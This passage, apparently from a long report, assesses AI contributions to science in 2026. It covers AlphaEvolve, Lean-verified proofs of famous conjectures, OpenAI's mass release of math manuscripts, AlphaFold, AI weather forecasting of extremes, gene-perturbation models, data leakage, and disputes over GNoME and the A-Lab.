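One of AlphaEvolve's first results, in 2025, was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve started from a program that searches for such methods, and scored each new version by how few multiplications its methods needed. After many rounds of rewriting, one version found a method that needs only 48. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the algebra and comparing all 16 entries with the correct formulas.

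AlphaEvolve had no example of a 48-multiplication method to learn from, because none was known. Its score could still show progress long before it broke the record, since a program that reaches 50 multiplications scores better than one that reaches 52. This is the "continuous reward" on Wei's checklist. A proof assistant offers less of it because it rejects a proof with even one gap, although its error messages show where the gap is.

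AlphaEvolve has also helped to design Google's AI chips and to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It uses the same loop to search for materials, but there the score is a proxy for laboratory results. The top-scoring candidates are only leads, according to Google DeepMind, and a laboratory still has to make and measure them.

### What a proof assistant checks

Most of the major results of 2026 are proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a widely used proof assistant that does this checking.

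Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a translation that fails to exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any supposed proof of it. A translation that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because a model could prove it.

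Checking a theorem's formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it.

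Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through. Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running a proof through several independently written checkers. The search model in the theory section requires a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, and this method is about as close as any field comes to having one.

### A release with a known denominator

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved, or made progress on, about 9% of them.

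*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI says most came from a single prompt to a single agent (reported in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000.

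Few mathematicians could match a 6% success rate on such a wide-ranging list of unsolved research problems. But the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems, even though it had the same training for all of them and mathematicians could in principle check any answer exactly, so good feedback was evidently not enough by itself. In the terms of the search model, the base rate of correct proofs may have been too low for the effort spent. The 9% is specific to this list and this budget. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and some of the remaining problems might be solved with a longer search.

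OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for frontier mathematics research. Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is a very low rate, but it reflects only the errors found in the first few days.

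About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. According to the Xena blog, 290 theorems have code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more than this. The blog's author had no reason to think that the code would fail closer inspection, but as of mid-November nobody had inspected it systematically. So Lean had not yet checked many of the results in the release, even though mathematics is the field with the best checker.

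In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the results. One is a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, which are used throughout signal processing, but the speedup is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy the method soon. He thinks some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

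### The major proofs of 2026

Several famous problems were solved in the second half of the year. A computer checked each proof, but people and models found the proofs in different ways.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who had never trained as a mathematician set an unreleased Claude model to work on it. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 further agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians then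 condensed the argument and looked for gaps, and a Lean version confirmed it.

In September, OpenAI used about ten thousand agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Finding the proof took 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The proof covers versions of the Millennium Prize problem with an outside force, but most people have the unforced versions in mind. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before. They held back another result, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because its Lean verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

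On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. No conventional paper accompanied it. Volunteers verified it in about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

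1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

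Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logs many of these runs. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added any further assumptions. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Checking is fast in these cases, but it still needs equipment. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

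### Problems without worked solutions

No model could have learned these proofs from examples, because nobody had written them. Open problems in mathematics would do badly on Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's checklist, whose criteria include large datasets of questions paired with answers. Exact feedback seems to have made up for the missing examples, much as it did in chess and Go.

The timing of the feedback matters, however. AlphaEvolve receives a score after every attempt, but in the zeta and Navier–Stokes work the Lean check followed the main search, so it could confirm the final argument but could not have helped the agents choose which early ideas to pursue. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were checked during the search or only afterward. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean verified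 it, or whether it used Lean's feedback to revise its work. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

If Lean did not guide the search, the models themselves must have been able to judge whether an argument was promising. They may have acquired this ability earlier, through training on problems with verifiable rewards. If so, the ability transferred from exercises with known answers to questions without them. But this transfer took place within mathematics, so it is weak evidence about whether the same skill would help a model choose a battery material.

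The models had no solutions to these problems to learn from, but they had centuries of published mathematics, full of worked proofs and techniques. Claude's bound on the zeta zeros drew on decades of earlier research, and Buckmaster and Alpöge extended a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. A chemist looking for a solid electrolyte also lacks examples of the final answer, but has far fewer reliable records of the steps towards it. The mathematical results therefore show that a system can do without worked solutions to the problem itself, but not that it can do without good data on the field.

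### Do the models only interpolate?

A common view is that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between examples they have already seen. How these results bear on that view depends on what people mean by "interpolate".

If interpolating means recalling a known answer or lightly altering it, the evidence against the view that AI only interpolates is very strong. First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians ran in February 2026, tested this with ten research problems that the organisers had kept unpublished so that no training data could contain them. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a model that writes proofs with another that criticises them in ordinary language, solved six within the week allowed, the best result of any entrant. Ten problems is a small sample, but the later proofs support the same conclusion. Some of the less famous questions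 in OpenAI's release might have had an overlooked answer in the literature, but the Riemann hypothesis did not.

Others mean that models only recombine known techniques and never invent new ones. This is harder to test, because someone has to understand a proof to say where its ideas came from. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through cases. Most were general arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain "the new ideas" in the Riemann proof, but that work has barely started. Even if every step turned out to be a familiar technique, recombination would have settled the best-known open problem in mathematics, so "only interpolating" would be a poor guide to what a model cannot do.

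Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, writes that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no generality outside domains where answers can be verified. Proving more theorems cannot settle this, because mathematical proofs can be verified. The weak results on judging research proposals and designing open-ended studies give his doubt some support, but the rapid gains on freelance projects count against its strongest form.

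### Who picked the problems

People supplied nearly all of these problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company evaluates its models on open research problems during development, so OpenAI chooses the problems. An Anthropic employee suggested the attempt that led to the zeta bound. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and moved the search towards one that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. An expert's judgement about where to search thus contributed to the most famous result of the year, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof without it.

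Famous open problems also remove much of the work of finding a good question, because mathematicians have already stated them precisely and agreed that they matter. A laboratory scientist often begins with a vague need, such as a safer battery, and has to turn it into a testable question.

Some mathematicians dislike the companies' choices. In September, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that using mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson points out that the group does not represent the whole profession, and compares the complaint to asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities.

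### More proofs than people can read

Results are appearing much faster than anyone can study them, and Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion". On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the company's internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems since its training began on 28 August. Two weeks later, 722 manuscripts were released.

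The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Checkers confirmed within a day that it is correct, but nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis holds, but mathematicians who hope to reuse the ideas still have most of the work ahead of them. AI may be able to do some of that work, but only readers can judge whether an explanation helps them, so progress will depend on slower and less exact feedback than proof checking provides.

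Outside pure mathematics, the backlog also includes checking whether results are correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field to work on, with access to papers and computing tools but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents verified their work by proof or computation where they could. Within weeks, the swarms had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

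The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean-style formal proofs cover some of the results. But they do not know how much of the rest is right, and some of it may not be new, which a proof assistant cannot detect. They also suspect that they are not able to judge some of the results. Because their report is a perspective on their own runs, it is better evidence that there is a backlog of unreviewed results than that those results are sound.

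The researchers released the unedited output as it stood on 25 September and invited others to repeat the experiment. The output also includes work in a sixth area, where the agents could not prove or compute the answers. In that area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

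## Case reports of prediction from large scientific datasets

Chemists and meteorologists have no equivalent of Lean for checking answers. In a few natural sciences, though, scientists have recorded enough measurements that developers can train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. The two best-known cases, protein structure and weather prediction, are well known because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often a large dataset is enough. Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes is a useful comparison because biologists tried similar methods there with a different kind of data.

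### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 its second version was so accurate that the organisers of the field's main contest declared the problem solved, as Hassabis recalls in his Nobel lecture.

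The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists have been filling since 1971. Its entries share a standard file format, and journals and funders began requiring researchers to deposit their structures, according to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*. RCSB PDB, the American organization that helps run the archive, estimates that replicating its contents would cost more than $23 billion. The archive passed 250,000 entries in February 2026, so the average cost is roughly $92,000 per structure.

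AlphaFold also drew on far larger databases of protein sequences, most of them without a known structure. Related sequences contain clues about shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close to each other. Reading a sequence costs much less than measuring a structure, and the added sequences helped AlphaFold learn more from the structures that had been measured.

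AlphaFold received feedback at two speeds. During training, a program could compare each predicted shape with the measured one almost instantly. In theory a protein settles into the shape with the least free energy, but nobody had to calculate that energy for AlphaFold because the archive already held the measured shapes. The slower feedback came from CASP, a contest that John Moult has run every two years since 1994. Contestants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, regard CASP's clear problem and consistent scoring as the critical groundwork for AlphaFold.

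A protein chain could take some 10^300 shapes, but real proteins fold within milliseconds, far too quickly to try them all. Some regularities must therefore guide the folding, and a model can learn them. AlphaFold's success did not come from the archive of known structures alone, because its developers also built evolutionary and physical constraints into its design.

AlphaFold performs poorly mostly where data are scarce. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* points out that it does poorly on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives to compare, and on antibodies, which vary too much for the comparison to help much. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites studies that attribute some of AlphaFold's successes with these proteins to structures it had memorised.

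Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of the protein and ligand together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four such models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems and found that accuracy clearly fell as the systems became less like the training examples.

However, the models do more than copy their training examples. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 3 put 92% of 489 ligands in the right area of an enzyme called Mac1, and it could accurately place ligands unlike those in its training data. An older docking program put 80% in the right area, even though it started from a measured structure of the enzyme. All the ligands bind to the same protein, so the test provides little evidence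 about unfamiliar proteins. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) found that another model, Boltz-2, reached the correct position for one ligand without moving towards its training examples, but for another ligand it favoured positions that resembled them, which made its prediction worse.

### Weather forecasting

AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. Four snapshots a day from 1979 to 2017 make about 57,000 examples. That is fewer than the number of protein structures AlphaFold started with, but each snapshot covers the whole planet in the same format.

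Hassabis counts weather among the problems that meet his criteria. A typical AI forecaster, however, learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, then repeats the step, rather than searching through candidates for a high score. The feedback is excellent because forecasters know within ten days how good a ten-day forecast was, and they get a new result every day.

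The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside those from its physical model in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AI's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physical model's. However, the physical model was better at predicting wind speeds measured at weather stations, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. It also uses a finer grid (9 kilometres, compared with the AI's 31), and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it indispensable for fine detail.

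A physical model helped to produce the training data for AI weather models, and most of them still need one to work out the current state of the atmosphere before they can make a forecast.

### Heat records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's physical model on local records for heat, cold and wind. The AI models did better on ordinary days but worse on records, as might be expected of models that learn from past weather. They predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, as if each place had a soft upper limit.

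Two studies in October disputed the explanation. The AI models each gave a single forecast, and their training favoured a value in the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. Suppose the record high somewhere is 40°C, and the temperature in five days will be either 42°C or 36°C with equal probability. The best forecast by squared error is 39°C. Whenever the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is three degrees too low, even though no better forecast was possible by that measure.

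Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting events after they happened was a problem, so they also selected cases by whether the forecast exceeded the record. The physical model still did better. But the AI models were predicting values in the middle of the possible outcomes, while the physical model was simulating one possible future.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record was broken, 0 if not).

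| Forecast | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for each record forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% | About 0.97 |

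The second row matters because weather services usually correct their raw forecasts before issuing them. The correction removed most of the physical ensemble's misses but made it predict too many records. The AI ensembles missed about as few records as the corrected physical ensemble and gave much more trustworthy probabilities.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year. These beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold at almost every range. As records fell by larger margins, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind. Wessel and colleagues found that the physical ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The studies used different datasets as the truth, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Van Velthoven and colleagues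 changed only the dataset used as the truth for the earlier single-forecast models, the ranking could reverse.

The forecasts of those earlier models may contain more information than is apparent in their raw form. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same statistical method to convert forecasts from the same three AI models and the physical model into probabilities. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi forecasts were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

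So the evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI weather models fail to predict record-breaking weather. But a local record is a weak test of whether a model can predict something new, because a temperature never recorded in London may be common in Madrid, and the model has learned from both. Similarly, GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because the rain resembled past extremes elsewhere.

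### Hurricanes

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they occupy only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble forecast location better than the physical one for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak, probably partly because its training data, ERA5, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones.

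Better data seem to improve predictions. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and from expert records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track and intensity were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The result surprised scientists because accurate intensity forecasts had seemed to require a much finer grid than the model's 28 kilometres. It is not yet known how the model forecasts intensity so well at this resolution.

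In live use, the advantage has been clearer for track than for intensity. DeepMind's model slightly beat the US National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead in 2025, according to the centre's own assessment (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*). By early September 2026, the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, but its intensity forecasts were only as accurate as the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The best intensity forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

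### Cells and genetic changes

Changing the activity of one gene in a cell alters the activity of many others. A program that predicted these effects could spare biologists many experiments. Several groups have therefore trained "foundation models" on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how genes influence one another.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning models. Their first test used data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

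The main comparison method added together the effects of changing each gene alone. If changing gene A raises a third gene's activity from 5 to 7 (on a logarithmic scale), and changing gene B raises it from 5 to 6, the prediction for changing both is 8. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method, even though it used no data on pairs.

Adding the two genes' separate effects works well because clear departures from the sum are rare. The researchers detected only 5,035 in about 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or 4%. A model that found these departures could be valuable even if its average error were higher than that of adding, but none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

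The second test covered genes that had not been changed in any of the training data. No deep model consistently beat either a small linear model or the average of all the training results.

The one method that did win consistently was a linear model first trained on experiments of the same kind in another type of cell. Pretraining the foundation models on millions of other cells added little. This suggests that the models lacked relevant data, since measurements of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together but not the effect of changing one. By contrast, the archive used to train AlphaFold contained protein structures, the same kind of data it had to predict.

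Relevant data are hard to collect in bulk because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The 19,264 genes measured in the first test could form about 186 million pairs, and the experiment covered 124 of those pairs in one type of cell.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. The developers of at least one model had deliberately left such cells out of its training. The researchers did ask the models' developers to review the study's code. One team sent a correction, but it made their model's results worse, so the researchers reported the original results.

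Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models, in a paper from the drug company Pfizer, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. A later comparison, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, reports the same pattern on four datasets for a related task, using other groups' responses to predict how one group of cells will respond to a stimulus.

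The dispute is now largely about scoring. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on data from ten experiments, and proposes a way to discount changes that many experiments have in common. If almost any genetic change puts a cell under stress, for example, a program can score well by predicting stress every time, without any information about the gene. A poor measure could therefore overstate how well the baselines perform, as well as hide what the deep models have learned. In protein prediction, by contrast, CASP had provided an agreed measure for decades.

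### How a large dataset can mislead

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into a model's training, so that the test partly measures memory. The same patient may appear in both the training and test data, or a model may predict high blood pressure from a list of drugs that includes treatments for it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The paper collected known cases instead of checking a random sample, so the figure shows that the problem is widespread but not what share of papers have it.

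Leakage can also change which model ranks first. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, Boltz-2 was the most accurate of three co-folding models on a set of proteins bound to peptides (short chains of amino acids) that overlapped with its training data. On complexes without such overlap, all three models did substantially worse, and Boltz-2 fell slightly behind the other two. Forecasts of future weather avoid this problem because the weather they are tested on hasn't happened when the model is trained, and CASP avoids it by testing models on unpublished structures.

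Differences between laboratories cause another kind of error. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the scans of infected patients and another most of the healthy ones. A model could then learn to recognise the hospitals' scanners, and it would pass any test drawn from the same two hospitals. A speaker in the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024) recalled a review of hundreds of efforts to diagnose COVID-19 by machine learning, which found none reliable. He blamed a lack of collaboration with radiologists, who might have spotted such flaws.

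Merging data from different sources is slow even when the measurements are sound. Channing and Ghosh cite a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months harmonising nine files from a cancer-imaging archive. The project found only 41 fields shared by three or more of the files.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee that what a model has learned will hold elsewhere. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that predicted the paths of planets very well but inferred forces that did not match Newton's law of gravity. This hardly matters for familiar orbits, but the wrong forces could produce wrong paths in an unfamiliar system, and further tests on familiar orbits would not reveal the problem.

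### What a comparable dataset would cost

At $92,000 each, the roughly 170,000 structures that AlphaFold started with represent about $16 billion of laboratory work. The total cost in another field would depend mainly on the cost of a single result. If making and measuring a new battery material cost $10,000, 170,000 results would cost $1.7 billion, and at $1,000 each they would cost $170 million. These prices are only illustrative, and the number of results needed is just as uncertain. Hassabis thinks AlphaFold barely had enough structures, and it also had related protein sequences, which have no obvious equivalent for materials.

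Time could be a tighter limit than money. If each synthesis takes a month and each bench runs one at a time, a thousand benches would need 14 years to produce 170,000 results. Robots can be much faster on suitable problems. A system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, described at the National Academies' workshop, ran about 100 experiments a day on growing carbon nanotubes. At that rate, it could produce 170,000 results in under five years, though all on one narrow question.

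Laboratories had already measured the structures for their own research, so nobody had to raise $16 billion for AlphaFold. Researchers deposited another 20,974 structures in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. At the same average cost, measuring those would have cost about $1.9 billion, while running the archive costs about $5 million a year. A field whose laboratories already make suitable measurements could therefore get a large dataset fairly cheaply by agreeing on a format and requiring deposits, including the failures that usually go unpublished. A field without such measurements would also need to fund them.

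Cell biologists are attempting this on a large scale. In 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, announced a project to collect data on a billion cells. The same year, the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, covering more than 1,000 drug treatments. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, also started a yearly contest to predict how cells respond, modelled on CASP. These efforts supply many more results from deliberate changes to cells, which the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggests the models need.

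Chemists can also calculate data, which is cheaper than measuring it. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains more than 100 million calculations by density functional theory, the method that gives battery researchers a proxy for stability. Such a dataset is uniform and can grow as fast as computing budgets allow, but a model trained on it will also learn the method's errors.

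## Case reports of discoveries that need laboratory or clinical tests

Laboratories and weather stations had already recorded the answers for protein shapes and past weather. Nobody has recorded how a new battery material, an unknown enzyme or an untried drug behaves, so someone has to make it and measure it, and the last measurements of a drug come from patients. As in mathematics, most of the evidence consists of case reports chosen for their success, often by the organisations that built the systems. The most useful reports are therefore those that include full counts of the candidates proposed and tested.

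### Crystals that are stable in a calculation

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, proposes new crystal structures. A neural network predicts the energy of candidate crystals, and density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical method, is then used to calculate the energy of the most promising ones. The network is trained further on the results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures that were stable according to the density functional theory calculations.

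"Stable" here means only that a compound has less energy than any mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition. A candidate with an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom is stable if the best competing mixture has −1.95. If someone then finds a compound that lowers the competing mixture to −2.02, the candidate is no longer stable. Similarly, all 2.2 million structures on GNoME's list were stable relative to previously known compounds, but only about 381,000 were still stable after Merchant and colleagues compared the new structures with one another.

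Computed stability is a proxy for whether chemists can make a material and use it. The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and leaves out the synthesis temperature, the reactions needed to form the crystal, and any useful properties it might have. Screening by computed stability can also reject good candidates. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter in practice.

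Merchant and colleagues also reported that 736 of the structures matched crystals that laboratories had made independently. These matches are evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals. GNoME did not lead to 736 new materials, as people sometimes imply when they quote the number, because the laboratories were not working from its list. The proportion matched, 736 out of 381,000 or 0.2%, is not a success rate either, because nobody has tried to make most of the other structures.

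In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that met the "trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which nobody would use in a product. They also objected to calling the entries materials, since nobody had shown that the compounds do anything useful. They were criticising what a search optimises when stability is the only score, and did not dispute GNoME's calculations.

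### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make some predicted compounds. Software proposed recipes, partly by learning from published syntheses, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Another program then identified the compounds in each product from how the product scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system tried another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the laboratory made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, of which 37% produced the intended compound.

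In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the program had fitted many of the patterns poorly. The predictions also put every kind of atom in its own fixed place, but in a real crystal two similar metals often share the same places at random, which is called disorder. They judged that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

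Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, and replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did make powders around the clock, but it leaves the claim of new materials with little support. The experiments were fairly quick. The program that interpreted them was an unreliable check on the results, and its errors all counted as successes.

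The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has since raised a similar objection to a result from MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with specified properties. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that MatterGen had designed a compound for a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and that a laboratory had made it and measured 169. Juelsholt argued that the product was the disordered form of a compound already in MatterGen's training data. Computed stability can still serve as a first filter, but researchers still need to identify carefully the material they made and search the older literature.

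### Co-Scientist's hypotheses

In biology, the best-known proposals come from Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist picked three drugs, and Peltz picked two others from his own reading and experience. According to Google DeepMind, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked fibrosis in tests on live human liver cells and also helped liver cells regenerate, while neither of Peltz's drugs helped.

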